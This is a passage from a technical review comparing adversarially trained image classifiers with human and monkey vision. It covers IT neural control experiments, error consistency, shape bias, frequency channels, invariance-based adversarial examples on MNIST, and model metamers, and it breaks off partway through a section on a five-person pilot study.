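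Later experiments tried to control several sites together. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) treated the responses of about ten IT sites as a point in a space with one dimension for each site. They looked for an image perturbation that would move the point in a chosen direction, such as increasing the response at site 3 while leaving the others unchanged.

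The intended effect is Δ · û, where Δ is the change in the sites' responses and û is a unit vector in the chosen direction. The side effect is the part of Δ perpendicular to û, divided by √(n − 1), where n is the number of sites. This division makes large and small groups comparable. PGD increased the predicted intended effect while keeping the predicted side effect within a small limit. The model was again a robust ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 2. The researchers fitted it to each animal overnight, using responses to more than 10,000 photographs.

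In four experiments on three monkeys, the average shift in the chosen direction was 2.7 standard deviations, compared with a span of about 4 for a site's responses to ordinary photographs. The shift was about 2.5 times the size of the side effects on individual images. When the researchers averaged the responses over images, it was nearly five times as large, because the side effects pointed in different directions and partly cancelled. In one striking case, a site that gave 54 to 294 spikes per second for the original images averaged 514 for the perturbed ones. Each image needed its own perturbation, since the model predicted that no fixed pattern would work on all of them.

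The model generally predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed. The robust network may differ from the brain, but errors in fitting it to the recording sites could also explain the gap. When the researchers replaced the monkey with simulated sites taken from the network itself, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was still five times smaller than predicted, even with as much fitting data as ImageNet could provide. Even a perfect model of the brain might therefore have overpredicted this ratio.

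These experiments used only robust networks to guide the changes to images. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a robust ResNet-50 with an ordinary one. They fitted both to responses from IT sites in regions that specialize in faces, and the two predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. For each of five reliable sites, they then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from a version that should suppress the site's response to one that should enhance it.

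The average correlation between the planned and recorded responses was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network's changes emphasized the outlines of faces, while the ordinary network's changes relied more on textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' recorded responses to these images.

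Ordinary photographs had hidden this difference. Features such as a face and the texture of its hair usually occur together, so a model can predict a neuron's response while relying on the wrong one. Changing the image in the direction that is important to the model's prediction separates the two. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports the same general finding from a larger evaluation, that a model which predicts neural responses accurately can't necessarily control them. Reznik and colleagues cite the resulting 2026 paper by Prince's group as evidence that adversarially trained models control neurons better than ordinary ones.

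Better neural control is evidence that robust networks use some of the same features as IT, but it doesn't show what the animal sees. In the 2025 experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations that looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers drove IT into states that photographs rarely produce. The researchers suggest that many different IT states may correspond to the same percept. They judged visibility by eye, and their published search objective doesn't limit the size of the pixel changes, so the perturbations can't be compared directly with those on the leaderboard.

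*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that electrical stimulation of visual cortex, chosen with the help of a model, changed monkeys' choices. It is not yet known whether a small image perturbation can move enough neurons in the right direction to do the same. Researchers could test this by training a monkey to report categories, estimating from its recordings which direction in IT best separates "dog" from "cat", and using a robust guide to perturb images so that the neural responses move in that direction. They would need to keep the perturbation's L2 length below about 6, the most that the ImageNet leaderboard allows, and update the guide each day using both the animal's answers and its neural recordings.

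## Comparing the errors, visual cues and image frequencies that people and robust models use

Researchers can compute adversarial perturbations only for networks, so it is fairer to compare networks with people by showing both the same unattacked pictures. Because both make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, most of the studies use sketches, silhouettes, noisy pictures and other unusual images.

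### Error consistency

Two observers who each get 80% of the images right may fail on the same images or on quite different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring the overlap with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters. Suppose observers i and j have accuracies p_i and p_j. If their errors are independent, the expected share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is

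$$c_{exp}=p_i\,p_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

*Error consistency*, κ, compares this with the share actually observed:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}.$$

Error consistency is 0 if two observers' errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 if they succeed and fail on exactly the same images.

For example, suppose a person classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and a network classifies 60 correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 48 and both wrong on 8, so c_exp is 0.56. If they are both right on 54 and both wrong on 14, c_obs is 0.68 and κ is 0.12/0.44, or 0.27.

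This pair could never reach a κ of 1. Even if the person correctly classified all 60 images that the network got right, c_obs would be 0.80 and κ would be 0.55. A difference in accuracy therefore limits how high error consistency can be. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low consistency between people and networks to this limit. Kappa also doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a bear a dog and the network calls it an oven, the two count as agreeing.

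Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. κ averaged 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between people and an ordinary ResNet-50. It was 0.711 between that ResNet-50 and a network of a different design. The 2025 paper attributes such high values between networks to biases in the networks' decisions. In that paper's comparison, which was based on neural recordings from monkeys, κ averaged 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between networks and monkeys.

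### Robust networks on unusual images

The largest comparison that includes robust networks is *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). In a laboratory, 90 people gave 85,120 answers to 17 sets of altered images. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a pattern that interrupted further processing, and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers gave the same images to 52 networks, including five ResNet-50s with different L2 training budgets, where a budget of 0 means ordinary training.

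| L2 training budget | Accuracy on the altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 0.203 |
| 1 | 54.7% | 0.224 |
| 3 | 53.0% | 0.239 |
| 5 | 50.1% | 0.240 |

Adversarial training made the networks' errors more like people's, even when the perturbations used in training were large enough to lower accuracy. Only three of the 52 networks had an error consistency above 0.240, and all three had at least ten times as much training data. The highest score was 0.281, for CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million web images to their captions. Error consistency between people was considerably higher.

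Some of the improvement may depend on the choice of baseline. Another ordinary ResNet-50 in the same comparison, from a standard software library, scored 0.208. The difference between the two ordinary ResNet-50s is about half of the apparent gain from adversarial training.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee human-like errors either. The Noisy Student network got 82.9% of the altered images right, well above the human average, but its error consistency was only 0.169. Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate networks made more human-like errors on five of the 17 image sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and images with conflicting shape and texture. On the other 12, where many networks matched or beat people, more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors.

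The stronger the networks' adversarial training, the more random image damage impaired them. Rotating pictures by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in their accuracy.

### Shape, texture and the choice of norm

An image with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, is called a *cue-conflict* image. An observer's *shape bias* is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape or the texture}}.$$

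Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, report an average shape bias of 96% for people and 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Across the five ResNet-50s, shape bias rose steadily with the training budget.

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A network that chose the shape on 30% of images, the texture on 10% and something else on the rest would have a shape bias of 75%, although it recognized fewer than a third of the shapes. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, avoid this problem by reporting how often the answer matches the shape, out of all cue-conflict images. They also compared L2 with L∞ training, choosing budgets that gave similar clean accuracy. These are their results for ResNet-50:

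| Images | Ordinary training | L2 budget of 3 | L∞ budget of 4/255 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict, scored by shape | 17.4% | 44.0% | 43.1% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 58.8% | 75.3% |
| Edge drawings | 23.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 87.1% |
| Blurred pictures | 39.0% | 40.3% | 38.5% | 56.1% |
| Fine detail only | 33.7% | 26.2% | 30.7% | 46.4% |
| Added noise | 38.0% | 26.1% | 26.3% | 55.4% |
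| Reduced contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 29.3% | 66.1% |

L∞ and L2 training each closed a little under half of the gap with people on cue-conflict images. The choice of norm mattered more for other images. L∞ training made the network better at using fine detail, and L2 training made it slightly better with blurred images.

The edge drawings help test what shape bias means because they show little except outlines. An observer who recognizes objects by shape as people do should find them easy. People got 87% right, but the adversarially trained network got only 26%, two points more than without that training. The robust network relies less on texture, but it still can't recognize most objects from a line drawing.

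Gavrikov and colleagues explain the results by the scale of the cues. Textures consist mostly of fine detail, which a small perturbation can alter, so adversarial training shifts a network towards coarser features such as overall shape. Accuracy then tends to fall on images whose mix of coarse and fine detail differs greatly from that of photographs, because adversarial training adds only slightly altered photographs. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain everything. For example, on photographs repainted in an artistic style, adversarial training made convolutional networks more accurate but a transformer less accurate.

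The collapse at low contrast may have a simpler cause, which is that lowering the contrast shrinks all differences between pictures. At 5% contrast, the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs would fall from about 130 to about 6.5. A network trained to ignore any change of up to 3 would then be ignoring changes almost half as large as that distance. People can adjust to a dim or faded scene, but adversarial training doesn't teach a network to do so.

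A small vision transformer shows the same trade-off as the convolutional networks. L∞ training raised its error consistency from 0.195 to 0.241 and its shape accuracy on cue-conflict images from 25.6% to 46.8%, but lowered its accuracy at reduced contrast from 98.9% to 47.6%. All these networks are weaker than the current leaders, so newer models may compare differently with people. The L∞-trained ResNet-50, for example, has a clean accuracy of 63.9%, compared with 78.6% for the Swin-L at the top of the ImageNet leaderboard.

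### The width of the frequency channel

The *spatial frequency* of a pattern is the number of light and dark cycles across the image. Broad shapes have low frequencies and fine textures have high ones. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks needed to recognize objects in 16 categories. Their method, *critical band masking*, came from research on hearing:

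1. Turn a photograph grey and reduce its contrast to 20%.
2. Add noise from a single band of frequencies. The seven bands are each an octave wide, meaning that the highest frequency is twice the lowest.
3. For each band, find the noise level that brings accuracy down to 50%.
4. Fit a bell curve to the observer's sensitivity across the bands. The width of the curve at half its height is the width of the observer's *channel*.

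Noise prevents recognition when its frequencies fall inside the channel and does little harm otherwise. The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and centred near 40 cycles per image, so people depended mainly on frequencies from about 28 to 56 cycles. This width comes from a curve fitted to data averaged across people, whereas curves fitted to each person separately had an average width of 1.43 octaves.

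The networks' channels ranged in width from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98 octaves (a 63-fold range of frequencies), for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 1. Among ResNet-50s that differed only in their training budget, channel width increased with the budget. Adversarial training therefore made the networks' channels less like the human channel, although it made their shape bias more like people's. This is surprising because, across all the networks, those with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias.

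There is little evidence for strongly robust networks. The method works only if an observer gets more than half of the grey, low-contrast pictures right before any noise is added. The study's supplement lists the ResNet-50s with budgets of 1, 3 and 5 among those that failed this test, although the main text gives a width for the network with a budget of 1. The widening therefore comes largely from networks with budgets of 0.5 or less, which is small for ImageNet. People score well above 80% on the same pictures, so the failures are another sign that robust networks do poorly at low contrast.

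The measured width also depends partly on overall sensitivity to noise. If a network fails at the weakest noise level in several neighbouring bands, its curve has a flat top and looks wide, whichever frequencies it relies on most. Peak sensitivity rose with adversarial training, so this effect could account for some of the widening. Subramanian and colleagues got similar channels for the networks they checked when they instead measured each one against its own noise-free accuracy.

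A model can be more sensitive to noise and still be adversarially robust, because the noise is much larger than the perturbations used in training. On a 224 × 224 image, even the weakest noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02, has an L2 norm of about 8. Training at a budget of 0.5 or 1 does not ensure robustness to changes that large, especially on pictures that have lost most of their contrast.

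Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust, but their own adversarially trained networks became more robust as their channels widened. This correlation was strong for attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.1 but not significant at the usual 4/255, where even weak adversarial training gave good protection.

### Where successful attacks change the picture

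Attacks on a network can also help locate the cues it uses. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks, looking for the smallest L2 perturbation to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that changed a network's answer. They then compared the perturbations with maps from ClickMe, a project in which people marked the parts of a picture that matter for recognition, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. Their alignment score is the rank correlation between the two, which is positive if the attack tends to change the important parts more.

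Fooling more accurate networks generally took larger perturbations, but those perturbations matched the human maps less well. The most accurate network, at 89.6%, had an alignment of −0.15, while one with 79.0% accuracy had 0.38. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s were a partial exception because they withstood large perturbations and had moderate alignment, but successful attacks on them still changed the background at least as much as the object.

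Linsley and colleagues got much better alignment by training networks on the ClickMe maps directly. Their *neural harmonizer* adds a penalty when the pixels that most affect the network's answer differ from the parts that people marked. A ResNet-50 trained this way was 14% more accurate than an adversarially trained one, but it was easier to fool. The average perturbation needed was 14.7, compared with 24.0 for the adversarially trained network. Using the same kind of map for training and testing makes the high alignment less surprising.

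Each attack ran for only three PGD steps, compared with 100 in AutoAttack's version, so a longer search would probably find smaller perturbations. The short search may be why one ordinary network appeared to rival the adversarially trained ones. The alignment score measures only where an attack changes the picture. An attack could concentrate on a monkey's face without making it look like any other animal, so good alignment is weaker evidence than the changes in what people saw in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments.

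### Judgments of similarity

Robust training has a clearer benefit when the task is to judge which pictures look alike. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used sets of three images for which people had chosen which of two pictures was more like a reference picture. CLIP turns each image x into a list of numbers φ(x), and the angle between two lists measures how similar the images are. One of their methods starts from an existing CLIP model and trains it to minimize

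$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2,$$

which keeps the list for an attacked image close to the original model's list for the clean one. The budget was 4/255. Nothing in this training used human judgments of similarity.

On NIGHTS, a set of synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, colour and shape, a CLIP model with a ConvNeXt design matched people's choices 87.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 90.6% after the robust training, and to 92.3% with a related method that uses class labels. On BAPPS, which contains small distorted patches of photographs, agreement rose from 68.2% to about 74%. Under attack, the original model's agreement with people fell to zero on both sets.

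Much of the robust model's advantage on NIGHTS comes from giving more weight to features the model already had. When Croce and colleagues trained both versions further on human choices from NIGHTS, the ordinary model reached 95.4% and the robust one 95.3%. On BAPPS, the robust model still led by nearly four points.

The same robust models lost accuracy at classifying clean images, possibly because classification relies on different features than judging whether two pictures look alike. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features with little meaning to people, which should help in judging similarity. But ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many breeds of dog, and fine details that are easy to perturb may help tell the breeds apart.

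### Human-like errors without adversarial training

Generative classifiers get closer to people on several of these measures without adversarial training. Jaini and colleagues turned text-to-image models into classifiers. With a model such as Imagen, they add noise to the test image, then have the model remove it separately for each class, given a description such as "a bad photo of a dog". They choose the class whose reconstructions are closest to the original image on average across different amounts of noise.

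| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B, an ordinary classifier with 22 billion parameters | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

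Imagen's error consistency with people is well above the 0.240 of the best adversarially trained ResNet-50, but far below the consistency between people. Its shape bias is slightly higher than the human average. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating images, because Imagen also differs from the ResNets in size and training data. Imagen does worse than people on rotated pictures and on pictures that contain only fine detail. The 17 sets include no adversarial perturbations, so its scores are not evidence of robust accuracy.

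The noise-trained ResNet-50s are a better controlled comparison. Training with random noise, of the kind used for diffusion models, gave about the same error consistency as adversarial training at an L2 budget of 5, but higher accuracy (57% versus 50%). Robust networks may therefore make more human-like errors because they depend less on fine detail, an effect that training with random noise can also produce. Their resistance to attacks may have little to do with these errors.

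Also adding the noise during testing raised shape bias from 57% to 78%, but accuracy fell by 14 points and error consistency dropped below that of the ordinary network. Noise hides texture more than it hides outlines, so a larger share of the answers that match either cue will match the shape. That can happen even if the network recognizes no more shapes than before.

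## Tests for changes that people see and robust models ignore

A classifier that answers "dog" to every image can withstand any attack on a dog photograph. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a constant classifier like this to show that stability alone proves little. Such a classifier's very low clean accuracy would expose it on a benchmark. But benchmarks score invariance errors as correct answers, so researchers look for these errors by reversing the usual attack. They change what people see and check whether the model's answer changes too.

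### Why no single budget prevents both errors

For an image x that people label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest change that makes people see another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}.$$

Here O gives the label that people would choose, and ⊥ stands for images that they can't assign to any class. An edit that makes an image unrecognizable therefore doesn't count.

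Suppose the smallest change that makes people read a particular handwritten 3 as an 8 has an L∞ norm of 0.25, but people still read the digit as a 3 after a different change of 0.35. Training at a budget of 0.2 doesn't cover the change of 0.35, so the model may make a sensitivity error there. A model that fully meets a budget of 0.3 must classify every image within that distance as a 3, including the one that people read as an 8, so it is certain to make an invariance error. Setting each image's budget just below ε*(x) would avoid these forced invariance errors but would still leave the larger harmless changes uncovered.

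This conflict would disappear if the distance measure matched human labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance d *aligned* if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class:

$$O(x)=O(x_1)\neq O(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\; d(x,x_1)<d(x,x_2).$$

With an aligned distance, a nearest-neighbour search could label any image using only one example per class. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 for two images with the same label and 1 for two with different labels.

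A perfect distance would therefore not make perfect recognition easier to achieve, but a better distance than the L∞ or L2 norm may still be possible. The robust CLIP models that match over 90% of people's similarity judgments on NIGHTS might provide one. A budget based on such a distance might cause fewer errors of both kinds.

### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST because it was then the only dataset on which networks could withstand large perturbations. The L∞ budgets they used, 0.3 and 0.4, correspond to about 76/255 and 102/255. At 0.4, an attacker can turn the black background a clearly visible grey.

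Jacobsen and colleagues describe how a classifier can easily resist such changes by first rounding every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so a shift of 0.4 rarely alters the rounded image. But if someone adds grey strokes to a 1 so that people see a 4, rounding removes the strokes and the network still receives a 1.

The automated attack by Tramèr and colleagues works as follows:

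1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and the training digits of other classes.
2. Rotate these training digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to six pixels, and shear and resize them. People should still give each one its original label.
3. Find the version closest to the test digit, such as a 3 that covers much of the 8.
4. Under an L∞ budget, move each pixel of the test digit towards this version as far as the budget allows.

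The L0 version of the attack is designed to change as few pixels as possible. It groups the differing pixels into clusters and uses a generative model to estimate which clusters are necessary to form the new digit. The successful L0 edits changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

The attack doesn't use the classifiers under test, so the same images can be used to test all of them. The team made 100 images for each setting, and one member also edited 50 digits by hand in a program that kept the edits within the budget. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of raters chose the same new digit.

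| Edit | Share of edits that changed the human label |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The raters were reliable, since all of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits.

The next table compares each model's ordinary robust accuracy, scored against the original label, with how often it matched the new human label on the automatically generated images that people relabelled. ABS is a digit classifier designed for robustness, and Binary-ABS is a version that rounds pixels to black or white.

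| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Match with new human label at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Match with new human label at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarial training at L∞ 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

At 0.3, the two models with the highest robust accuracy never gave the new label. The column covers only 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. Still, on the seven images where only one of the undefended and adversarially trained networks matched people, it was always the undefended one. A split this one-sided would happen by chance about once in 64 times. The undefended network was also a poor model of human perception, since it missed two-thirds of the new labels.

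Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at a range of budgets and found that larger budgets made invariance errors more common. Even networks trained below 0.1 made more of them than the undefended network. Excessive invariance also extended further beyond the training budget than robustness did. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, but it still made more invariance errors than the undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

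### A certificate for the wrong answer

One of the networks was mathematically proven to have a robust accuracy of at least 87% at L∞ 0.4. On the 100 automated images made within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it matched the human label 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

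These two scores equal the shares of images on which the edit failed to change the human label, as one would expect from a model that almost never changes its prediction when the digit changes. The drop from 63% to 12% therefore reflects more effective edits rather than a weaker model.

The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where people would choose another. The handmade edits changed the human label on 88% of a random sample of digits, so a classifier that agreed with people on every image could have a robust accuracy of at most about 12% at this budget. Since the certificate covers 87% of the test set, at least three-quarters of the digits should have a nearby version that people read differently but the network provably labels the same. With only 50 edited digits, that share could be off by several points. At a budget of 0.3, the handmade edits imply a limit of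 about 74% for such a classifier, but the adversarially trained network scores 92%.

A network can be this stable and still label ordinary test digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues explain how with a toy problem in which the true class z is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁ = z/2, determines what people see. Another, x₂, is also +1 or −1. In general it matches z only slightly more often than chance, but in a tidy dataset it almost always does. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.99 can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, which changes the human label, but can't move x₂ from 1 to below 0. Robust training at that budget therefore favours a classifier that uses only x₂. This classifier scores almost perfectly on the dataset, even under attack, although outside it x₂ has almost nothing to do with what people see.

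MNIST seems to contain features like x₂. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, and it remains one after changes of 0.4. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the networks agree with people more often, but the ones trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

Another remedy is to add relabelled digits to the training data. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) had ten people label 500 images from the automated attack and tested their networks on 100 handmade ones.

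| Training | Accuracy under PGD at L∞ 0.3 | Match with people on handmade images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, with relabelled digits | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Mixing the two kinds of image recovered 13 points of agreement with people but lowered robust accuracy by 10 points. The human labels mattered, because agreement on the handmade images fell below 30% when Rauter and colleagues instead retrained finished networks using labels from the attack algorithm.

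### Natural images at smaller budgets

The MNIST budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 leaderboard's 8/255 and 19 times ImageNet's 4/255. The argument about misaligned distances applies to any dataset, but a budget forces invariance errors only if it exceeds ε*(x) for some images. How often that happens at today's budgets must be measured.

Larger perturbation budgets allow changes that can alter what people see in an image. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain print, and perturbations of 32/255 that turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. Some groups had already tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes of 32/255. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) say that some perturbations of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 change the human label and others don't. They argue against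 simply raising the budget in existing training methods and propose a method meant to keep the network's answers in line with people's. It also beat the standard methods of the time at 8/255.

At 8/255, the evidence comes from the invalid images among the CIFAR-10 leader's failures. People saw a different class in some of them, so ε*(x) is below the budget for a few test images. The network also changed its answer on these images, so they don't count as invariance errors, in which the network keeps its original answer. If an image on which the leader withstands AutoAttack has a version within 8/255 that people would put in another class, the network very probably still gives that version the original label. Counting these cases would require an attack designed to change what people see. Tramèr and colleagues suggest computing the attack with a network that is robust to very small perturbations,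 much as Gaziv and colleagues later did with larger changes to ImageNet pictures.

None of these examples shows an ImageNet image changing class within the 4/255 budget. Turning the goldfinch into a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, three times the largest the budget allows, and alters individual pixels by far more than 4/255. The tradeoff is therefore well established for MNIST at large budgets, probable for a small share of CIFAR-10 images, and so far theoretical for the ImageNet leaderboard.

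### From a goose to a terrier without changing the label

Other tests set no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this because removing the limit makes the task trivial. If a model labels an unaltered photograph of a cat as a dog, that photograph counts as a changed version of every dog picture. Tests without a limit therefore need some further requirement to be informative.

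Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, required a continuous path. They start from one photograph, such as a goose, and move towards another, such as a Scottish terrier, while the model stays confident that it has a goose. Let g be the gradient of the loss for "goose" at the current image x, and Δ the difference between the terrier photograph and x. Each step follows only the part of Δ that is perpendicular to g,

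$$\Delta_\perp=\Delta-\frac{\Delta\cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\,g,$$

because a small move in that direction barely changes the loss. A small correction then restores any lost confidence.

The final images looked almost exactly like the target photographs. Their average L2 distance from the target was about 3 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 11 for one adversarially trained at L∞ 4/255. Compared with the original terrier photograph, the final image is still a terrier, but the model calls it a goose, which is a sensitivity error. The robust network did better in this respect because the search had to leave more traces of the goose in the picture.

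The new finding is that the robust network stays confident in the source class along the straight line from the source photograph to the final image. Its average confidence on that line was 93%, slightly above its 88% for the source photographs. With images from ordinary targeted attacks, confidence falls almost to zero partway along the line. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes under-sensitivity worse, because the robust ResNet-50 also stayed confident over more of the space between these paths. Their evidence from a vision transformer is less clear. They judged similarity with automatic measures and their own eyes, without human raters.

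### Metamers

*Metamers* are different mixtures of light that look exactly the same colour. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to networks. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activations (internal values) as a given photograph at some stage of a network.

To make a metamer, they recorded a photograph's activations A at one stage of the network. They then took an image of random noise, with activations A′, and adjusted its pixels in 24,000 steps to reduce ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖. They kept the metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's better than those of a million random pairs of images matched each other, and if the model gave the metamer and the photograph the same class. Each later stage uses only the output of the stage before it, so when one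 stage matches, the later ones match too. If people share the network's invariances, they should recognize the same object in the metamer.

Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs from 16 categories. In each experiment, about 20 online participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose a category. For all ten standard networks in the main experiments, participants recognized metamers from early stages well, but their accuracy fell to nearly chance (one in 16) for metamers from the last stages. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise.

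Metamers from all five adversarially trained vision networks were significantly more recognizable than those from standard networks, though people still recognized the late-stage ones less well than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't make metamers more recognizable. Neither did training on images with altered textures, which increases shape bias, so a preference for shape can't explain the improvement.

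This is compatible with the MNIST result, where robust training made networks less responsive to changes that people see, because the two tests measure different things. The digit test measures whether a network gives the same answer when an image changes within a budget large enough to reach other digits. A metamer must reproduce a whole set of activations and can be any distance from the photograph. Tramèr and colleagues cite a related finding, that robust networks rarely give similar class scores to two images that people label differently, and see no conflict with their own. A network can have more human-like internal features and still give the wrong answer near a boundary that its training pushed too far out.

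Networks with higher robustness scores didn't reliably produce more recognizable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognizability was 0.31 and not statistically significant, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest relationship. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filters out fine detail before shrinking its internal images, and the other has a first layer that imitates the brain's primary visual cortex. The first network's metamers were much easier to recognize.

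### Shared and individual invariances

Other networks also failed to classify the late-stage metamers of most standard networks, and people tended to recognize the metamers that other networks could classify. Feather and colleagues infer that each network has its own invariances, which the task doesn't require, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

If so, an image that is a metamer for several networks at once should be easier to recognize. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this by adjusting each image for one network after another in short turns. Late-stage metamers became recognizable for groups of convolutional networks, both standard and robust. Those from a group of robust transformers looked natural but were harder to recognize. This is relevant here because the listed ImageNet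 leader is a transformer. However, Lukas and colleagues assessed the images with other networks and image-quality measures, not with human participants.

People sometimes judge that robust networks' metamers resemble the original photographs. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues asked people to choose whether a metamer looked more like the original photograph or the noise from which the search started. People chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for a ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 3, and 5.3% of the time for an ordinary ResNet-50. This choice is easy, since even a poor likeness of a bird looks more like a bird than like noise. But people also matched 97% of the robust network's metamers to the right photograph when choosing among three similar ones.

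Architecture also mattered on CIFAR-10. Two adversarially trained networks had similar robust accuracy (50.9% for a ResNet-18 and 48.4% for a VGG16), but people chose the original for 96% of the ResNet's metamers and only 39% of the VGG's.

A search that starts from noise doesn't specifically look for the metamer that least resembles the photograph. Nanda and colleagues therefore added a term that favors images that differ from the photograph according to LPIPS, an automatic similarity measure. By that measure, the share of metamers closer to the photograph than to the noise fell from 51% to 14% for the robust ResNet-50, and from 42% to 0.3% for a robust ResNet-18.

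These low figures probably overstate the disagreement with people. LPIPS had accepted only about half of the robust ResNet-50's ordinary metamers, while people had accepted nearly all of them. The search also targeted LPIPS directly, so it could exploit the measure's flaws. Nanda and colleagues didn't show these worst-case images to human raters.

A model could pass Feather and colleagues' metamer test without recognizing anything, simply by copying its input. The test also can't be run in reverse, because no one can make metamers for an individual person's visual system. People, like models, may therefore have invariances that others don't share.

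### Heavily altered images and a five-person pilot

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) describes large, obvious changes to images that don't change the model's answer. The attack lowers the loss for the correct class while keeping the image at least a set L2 distance from the original. At a distance of 16, which is 32 times the leaderboard's L2 budget, the pictures had become coloured noise, but an ordinary ResNet-18 still gave the original CIFAR-10 label with almost 100% confidence.

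Five people labelled some of these images and could answer "cannot tell". As a control, they saw images with random noise of the same L2 norm.

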